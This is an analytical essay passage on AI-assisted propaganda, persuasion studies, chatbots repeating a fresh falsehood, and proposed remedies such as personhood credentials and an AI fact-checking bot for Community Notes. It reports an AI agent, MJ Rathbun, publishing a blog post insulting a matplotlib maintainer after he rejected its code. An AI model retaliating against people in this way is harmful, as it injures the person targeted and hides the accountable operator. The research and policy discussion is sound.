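Dark Clark is the first operation OpenAI has rated as high as 5. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Dark Clark's operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament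 then suggested barring Bandera's admirers from the country.

AI had little to do with this success. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The same operation ran a fake research center whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the center published was the employees' own research. OpenAI also warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are not reliable evidence of their influence.

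The Iranian case is better evidence that AI can help. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors under seven false names, and OpenAI found almost 100 that had appeared in print or online. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier, a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. But some of the articles didn't need an editor's approval. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and post without prior review by staff.

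The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports OpenAI's wider finding, from 30 operations over two and a half years, that those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This supports DiResta's view that distribution matters more than production. However, part of the pattern results from how the scale is defined, because an article earns a 4 by entering mainstream media even if hardly anyone reads it. In the earlier China-origin case, OpenAI said it could not independently establish how much engagement the planted articles received.

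A convincing front doesn't guarantee an audience either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes another Russia-linked operation, which used ChatGPT to build a research institute with papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to be on it. Its posts reached few people.

### Persuasion in experiments

Breakout ratings measure how far material spreads. To find out whether it persuades people, researchers have to ask those who have read it. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative propaganda* with articles from DC Weekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet.

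Until September 2023, the site mostly copied other outlets' stories word for word. On September 20, it began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. The operators revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes with the articles, including a statement that the text favored Republicans and Trump, as instructed. The researchers collected 22,889 articles from the months before and after the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period. Topics also became more varied, with the average score on the researchers' measure of diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45.

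They then showed articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults, choosing ten from before the change and ten from after it. Each participant rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible the website seemed. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site about equally credible whichever period the article came from.

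So AI gave the operators more than twice as many articles with no detectable loss of quality. This finding is about production, even though it comes from a persuasion experiment. The researchers can't rule out the effects of other changes at the site in the same month, and Wack told Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, that the results apply only to this campaign. The rewritten news served mostly to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper, so that the operation could use it to launder a few invented stories. One of these, about yachts that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had supposedly bought, reached tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress.

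Conversation may persuade more than articles do. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) discusses research in which talking to a chatbot shifted voters' preferences between candidates, and other research in which it durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Rand also worked on an experiment that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a better strategy added up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

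These experiments measure how propaganda affects people who are already paying attention. On social media, a propagandist has to get their attention first. In a hypothetical operation targeting a million voters, a post reaches 1% of them, and 5% of those who see it read the linked article. If the article moves each of those 500 readers 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average shift across the million voters is 0.005 points. Of the figures in this calculation, an experiment supplies only the effect on each reader.

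Readers who find an article on their own also differ from paid participants. Many already agree with it, so it can change their views less, and others see a rebuttal directly underneath. Survey experiments can also understate persuasion, because a single reading doesn't reproduce months of repetition or a recommendation from a trusted friend. The AI copy of an Iranian activist came closer to experimental conditions, since it spoke with people who already knew him. A record of those conversations wouldn't by itself show whether it changed their minds.

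### Changing the conversation

In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) question whether persuasion is the right test. They note that earlier research on foreign influence campaigns, including two studies of the Internet Research Agency's work on Twitter, found no change in attitudes or votes. Such studies compare people who saw the propaganda with similar people who didn't. But if a story spreads widely, many in the second group will hear it from someone else, and the comparison will understate its effect. A campaign may also succeed without changing anyone's opinion, by changing which subjects people discuss. Politicians who see their supporters talking constantly about corruption in Ukraine may act on it.

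The Clemson team tested this on Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that had used DC Weekly. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the campaign released 11 false stories about luxuries that Zelensky or his wife had supposedly bought, including a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewelry. These stories suited the test because almost nobody had used words like "Bugatti" or "Cartier" in connection with Zelensky before. For each story, the researchers measured how much the conversation after its release differed from that of the previous four weeks.

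| Share of posts or searches about Zelensky | Before release | Release week | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 | No clear change |
| Posts on X implying he was corrupt | 10.2% | +6.8 points | No clear change | No clear change |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 | +0.8 |

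On average, a new story took up about 8% of the conversation about Zelensky in its first week. Linvill said in an interview that any marketing company would celebrate such a share (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). The total share of posts implying corruption also rose from about 10% to 17% for a week. This rise matters more because it shows that the new stories didn't merely replace older accusations. Fact-checkers examined nearly every story, often quickly, but posts correcting the corruption claims made up less than 0.4% of the conversation.

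This is the best evidence so far that a covert campaign can have an effect outside the laboratory, and it qualifies the statistics about tweets that got no likes. But the effect was brief. The share of posts about Zelensky that implied corruption rose by 6.8 percentage points in 11 of the 78 weeks. Averaged over the whole period, that is about one point, or roughly 11 posts in every hundred instead of 10. Warren and colleagues suggest that the whole campaign may have had a sustained influence over 7% to 10% of the discussion of its targets, but this assumes that dozens of stories they didn't measure worked equally well.

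The method has other limits. Some of the counted posts came from influencers the campaign had paid, and a person who searched for "Zelensky Bugatti" may have been checking a story they doubted. Fake accounts could have inflated the totals, although the results held up when the researchers dropped the accounts with the fewest followers, and a French government investigation had found no widespread use of bots. The study also does not isolate the effect of AI. The campaign spread its stories mainly through paid influencers, which closely fits DiResta's account of distribution and would have been possible without a language model.

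### Are the fears overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case against alarm in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in 2023. They addressed the fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. On the first, they argued that the internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone consumes. Most people see little of it, and a small minority goes looking for it, so demand limits consumption more than supply does. On the second, they pointed out that people could already fake pictures, and that crude methods often work well enough. The later Springfield rumor, for example, relied on a real photograph of a man with a goose. On the third, they found little evidence that tailored messages persuade much better than ordinary ones, and noted that a tailored message still has to reach its target.

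Much of the later evidence supports their argument. DC Weekly published more articles, but they were no more persuasive. OpenAI's fake commenters attracted little attention, and personalization was a minor factor in the Science experiment. The argument is weaker for long conversations with chatbots, which can answer each objection, although people still have to want to have those conversations.

Several people have replied to this skepticism, not only DiResta. The Clemson researchers made the agenda-setting argument, which resembles her point that the cat rumor kept immigration in the news even among people who didn't believe it. She shares the worry that fakes give people an excuse to dismiss genuine evidence. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) goes further and describes a "crisis of authenticity and trust". The concern is reasonable, but a count of fakes can't confirm it. Researchers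 would need to show that people reject more true material after seeing false material. The Facebook users who congratulated a nonexistent child on a painting made the opposite mistake of believing something false.

Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, makes the newest argument, that chatbots themselves now spread propaganda, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, which had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential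 candidate, in 2024.

The next morning NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI Overview that Google displays above its search results, citing pages that didn't mention the claim. Brandt attributes this to a "data void", a period in which a new claim is circulating and no reliable source has yet addressed it. Search engines have had the same weakness for years. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited without setting out to fool the chatbots.

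Brandt argues that a chatbot makes a lie seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and can spread it to a much larger audience than a social media post can. The first claim is persuasive, because someone who asks whether Talarico has faced such an accusation has probably already heard the rumor and wants to check it, and in this case the chatbot would have confirmed it. Testing the second claim would require data that Google and Microsoft hold on how many people asked the question before the answers changed. The video's 850,000 views measure its reach on X, but by DiResta's rule they don't show how many viewers believed it or voted differently.

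## The remedies DiResta proposes

In a 2023 report on language models, Goldstein, DiResta and their colleagues also examined defenses. They reasoned that a propagandist needs a model that writes convincingly, access to that model, a way to spread the text, and an audience that will believe it. A defense can target any of these four needs. The researchers judged each proposal by whether it was technically possible, whether institutions would adopt it, what harm it might do and how much it would achieve, and none did well on all four criteria.

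Developers could train models to keep to the facts. But propaganda often consists of selected or slanted true statements, and the researchers warned that a more truthful model might also be more persuasive. AI companies could control access by vetting their customers and capping how much text each one generates. A company that does this risks losing business to competitors that don't, and propagandists can switch to those competitors too. AI companies could also slow the spread of propaganda by storing what their models write and helping platforms check suspicious batches of posts against it. This wouldn't work for encrypted services such as WhatsApp, and propagandists could defeat exact matching by changing a few words. Schools and other institutions can teach media literacy, and there is some evidence that this helps people tell real news from fake. But lessons in spotting fake accounts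 often rely on mistakes that AI can avoid, and people who learn that anyone online may be a bot have a new excuse to ignore arguments they dislike.

Models with downloadable weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) undermine controls on how models are built and who can use them. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model or see what they do with it. Goldstein and colleagues expected access restrictions to work only while no public model was as capable and as easy to use, and thought a determined state could build its own model anyway. The agent-run campaigns of 2026 relied on models with downloadable weights. Controls on closed models still have some value, since OpenAI and Anthropic have caught operations by monitoring their own users. But those controls don't affect people who use downloaded models, and DiResta's later proposals mostly concern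 how propaganda spreads and whether people believe it.

### Personhood credentials

In the 2023 report, DiResta and her co-authors also considered making people prove they were human before they could post. They doubted this would stop a well-funded operator, who could buy SIM cards or pay people to pass a video test. They also worried that passing the test would make a fake account more credible.

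The next year, DiResta and 31 other authors proposed a stronger check. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. The credential relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break strong cryptography.

A government, company or nonprofit could issue the credentials. The issuer has to check that each applicant is a person who hasn't already received one. It could do this with an identity document, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or statements from other people who vouch for the applicant. For example, a state might offer a credential to everyone with a tax number.

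In one possible design, each person who enrolls adds a single public key to the issuer's list and keeps the matching private key secret. To open an account, the person's device gives the service a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the device holds a private key matching some entry on the list without revealing which one. The device also computes a number from the credential and the identity of the service. A credential always produces the same number at a given service, so the service can recognize a second attempt to sign up. The number is different at each service, and nobody can connect one to another.

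| | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | That an applicant has claimed a credential | Where or when the holder uses it |
| Service | That the user holds a valid credential, and whether that credential already has an account there | The user's name, which credential it is, or what the user does elsewhere |

The design keeps these secrets even if the issuer and the service pool their records.

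Limiting each person to one credential per issuer makes fake accounts harder to create in bulk. The most verified accounts one person can open on a platform is the number of issuers it accepts multiplied by the number of accounts it allows per credential. If a platform accepted three issuers and allowed one account per credential, a farm of 200,000 verified accounts, the size that X announced in August 2026, would need credentials from at least 66,667 people. The operator would need another credential to replace any account the platform suspended.

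But the 200 accounts in that farm that were posting about AI and energy would need only 67 people, and a government could easily recruit that many. Credentials would therefore work better against large networks than small ones. They would also do little about paid influencers, who are real people and could get credentials. Adler and colleagues accept that a verified person can still post AI-generated falsehoods, but argue that these will spread less without a crowd of fake accounts to promote them. This is plausible for operations that depend on fake accounts, but Storm-1516, the Russian campaign with the best evidence of an effect, relied mainly on paid influencers.

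The proposal fits best where an institution needs to count people. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to the Federal Communications Commission about its repeal of net neutrality rules. A limit on comments per person would have addressed that problem directly, whether people or machines wrote them.

### AI agents and accountable people

DiResta extended the argument to AI agents in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, an essay published in Noema magazine on June 30, 2026. The essay begins with an agent called MJ Rathbun, which submitted code to matplotlib, a popular open-source charting program. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the program, rejected the code. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping and called him weak and insecure. The attack did him little harm, but the person who had set up the agent stayed hidden and never had to answer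 for it.

DiResta distinguishes two problems. In "Sybil collapse", one person runs so many convincing agents that reviews, petitions and votes no longer measure how many people hold a view. ("Sybil attack" is the computer-security term for using many false identities.) In "attribution collapse", nobody can tell whether an agent is impersonating a person, carrying out that person's instructions or acting on its own judgment. She proposes that an agent disclose that it is automated and show that a person has authorized it to do a particular task. The person could withdraw that authority at any time.

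DiResta wants "a morally and legally accountable person somewhere in the chain". The credential from the 2024 paper provides only part of this. A website could use it to suspend a person whose agent misbehaved, and that person couldn't get back in by using a new agent. But as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, a victim has to know who the person is in order to sue, and the credential hides their identity. It could have helped a website bar Rathbun's operator without telling Shambaugh who the operator was. DiResta proposes varying the requirement, so that banks, courts and health services ask for more proof while much of the internet remains open to people who provide none.

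### Objections to the credentials

Critics of digital identity worry first about privacy. Even if the cryptography works, people may stop speaking freely if they fear that someone could link their posts to their names. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers should store as little data as possible and submit to outside audits. They concede that websites could still track visitors through their browsers, and that a dishonest service could trick people into uploading identity documents by pretending to recheck their credentials.

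DiResta also worries about what institutions will do with a credential once it exists. The United States introduced the Social Security number in 1936 to keep records of payments, and the paper card stated that it was not for identification. The tax agency adopted the number in 1962, banks had to collect it starting in 1970, and it became a national identifier in practice. Good cryptography wouldn't prevent the same thing from happening to a personhood credential, because a bank or government can make even a credential that protects privacy compulsory. The safeguards DiResta proposes are therefore mostly rules, such as asking people to prove no more than a situation requires.

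Credentials could also exclude people, since about 850 million have no official identity document. The 2024 paper's main answer is several kinds of issuers, so that someone without a passport could use a fingerprint or ask friends to vouch for them. But each alternative leaves out other people. DiResta points out that manual labor can wear away fingerprints, that eligible people in India have reportedly lost food rations because of failed checks in the Aadhaar identity system, and that newcomers and isolated people may have nobody to vouch for them. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents, and other issuers would help only if the government couldn't block them too.

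Having several issuers is also meant to keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. An issuer could invent people, or decide which services may use its credentials. Adler and colleagues recommend audits and published code as further checks. In leaked audio from 2025, the founder of Humanity Protocol, an early issuer, admitted that it had verified only about one million of the roughly nine million human IDs it had issued. Two of the paper's three lead authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World, an issuer that scans irises. The paper discloses Altman's role and endorses no particular system.

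Finally, people can lend or sell their credentials. DiResta expects a trade in "mule" accounts like the one banks already fight. The paper proposes making credentials expire quickly, rechecking who holds them, and limiting each one to a few accounts so that a buyer gets little for the money. Its defenses partly conflict, because every additional issuer gives users more choice but also gives each seller another credential to sell. DiResta accepts that some fraud will remain, since trying to eliminate it would mean constant demands for proof.

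Low public demand may be the most serious obstacle for her purposes. In a November 2025 survey she conducted with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of respondents said they would use such credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would use them for social media. If three quarters of a platform's users don't have a credential, readers can infer almost nothing from a missing one. But if nearly everyone has one, readers may dismiss the people who don't, including those with good reasons for avoiding it.

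### An AI notewriter for Community Notes

DiResta has also tried using AI to correct rumors through Community Notes, X's program in which users write corrections that appear only when raters with differing views agree on them. She has supported the idea since 2022, because people who distrust professional fact-checkers may accept a correction from other users. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a bot she built to write notes after X opened the program to AI.

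Her bot monitors requests for notes on posts about American elections. It has to identify what a post claims, where and when the event supposedly happened, and what really happened. Several models sort the requests, draft corrections from the evidence the bot finds, and check one another's output. DiResta approves each note before the bot submits it, and human raters then decide whether it appears.

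By then AI was already writing much of what the program published. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta found that X itself runs the six AI notewriters that dominate the program. R Street, a free-market think tank, concluded in a study that AI notewriters outperform human ones, although raters often complained that the AI notes were unnecessary. AI notewriters also make mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a video of a "No Kings" protest that received a false AI-written note, and people spread a screenshot of the note before raters had finished judging it.

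DiResta's bot had trouble finding evidence. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, and officials sometimes explain an incident only on Facebook or X, where the bot may not be able to retrieve the explanation. The bot can then find the information only if a journalist or fact-checker repeats it elsewhere. When a rumor is new, there may be nothing to retrieve because no one has yet found out what happened, and on Election Day the officials who could find out are busy running the election. Officials could solve part of the problem by letting bots read their sites.

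Getting raters to agree was the harder problem. DiResta had already studied this problem in a rumor about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2, 2026. The next night, the Associated Press's automated feed loaded a batch of results in two steps. It first added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the incumbent, Karen Bass. Sixty seconds later, it added the votes for another group, which included Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than Bass's 12,850. But someone had taken a screenshot between the updates, and posts claimed that Pratt had won none of the 24,000 votes.

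The county's records refuted the claim, and the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles called it false after reviewing them. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, examined 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim, with about 25 million combined views. Fifty-one notes corrected the claim and eight defended it. X had shown none of them as of June 10, when she downloaded the data. Fifty of the accurate notes had stalled, nearly all because raters disagreed rather than because too few had voted.

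DiResta concludes that the agreement rule works well for scams, miracle cures and AI-generated images, which no party has a reason to defend, but that it can let one side block accurate notes on partisan claims. The data show the deadlock more clearly than its cause. Raters come from the people who see a post, so a rumor that circulates mostly among one candidate's supporters may draw raters mostly from that side. DiResta acknowledges this possibility but doubts that it explains why notes failed on posts with millions of views. She also chose the case because the system had failed, so it doesn't show how often accurate notes stall.

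An AI notewriter can't solve this problem by working faster. AI had written 13 of the notes on the Pratt rumor, and X's drafting tool at first confirmed that the screenshot was real without checking whether the claim was true. X could loosen the agreement rule, but notes would then lose some of the cross-party support that makes them credible. DiResta sees the notes as a complement to professional fact-checks, which the notes usually cite. As of November 9, six days after the midterms, her website listed no post on how her bot had performed during the elections.

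DiResta has also considered middleware as a remedy. This is outside software that lets users choose how their feeds are filtered, and she summarizes a report on it in *Writing*, the publications page of her website. Middleware could reduce the power of the big platforms, but its spread has long depended on their cooperation. Newer networks such as Bluesky and Mastodon are more open to it.

### Independent analysis of takedowns

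Users can correct a false claim about an election, but they can't uncover a covert network from its posts alone. A platform has better evidence, including IP addresses, login patterns and shared devices, but only from its own service. DiResta argues that outside researchers are needed because they can follow an operation across platforms and look for evidence of who ran it. Researchers who received Twitter's data on the six networks targeting the 2022 midterms also found a few Iranian accounts active on Reddit. In other cases, researchers' findings sometimes supported a platform's account of who was responsible and sometimes didn't.

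Outsiders can also report that an alarming network reached almost nobody. Twitter released the 2022 data on October 26, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, and the researchers published their analysis on November 1, a week before the vote. Platforms later stopped sharing such data. Adler and colleagues add that in 2023 Twitter ended the free data access researchers had used to estimate the number of bots, and that other companies also restricted outside research. If a platform announces a takedown without releasing the posts, the public has to trust its account of who was behind them and can't check whether they reached anyone. The loss of data also affects DiResta's other proposals. Adler and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure how many accounts AI runs, and without one, nobody could tell how well personhood credentials were working.

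Critics object that such research pressures platforms to remove lawful speech. A company that fears bad publicity or new regulation may delete whatever a prominent university identifies, especially if the researchers are in touch with the government. They made this charge against the Election Integrity Partnership. DiResta replies that platforms often ignored the partnership's reports, but that reply is weak on its own, since a company can refuse some requests and still feel pressure over others. Her defense of the takedown studies is stronger, because the platform had removed the accounts before the researchers analyzed them.

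The two sides may be closer on takedowns than their quarrel suggests. Sarah Rogers, the State Department official who accused the partnership of censorship, praised X's August announcement as a shift toward "counterspeech and exposure". DiResta replied that the Observatory and the old Twitter had done the same thing for years. Researchers could return to that work without reporting posts that are still online. They would avoid the practice critics object to most, but would have to rely on platforms to catch operations that are still running.
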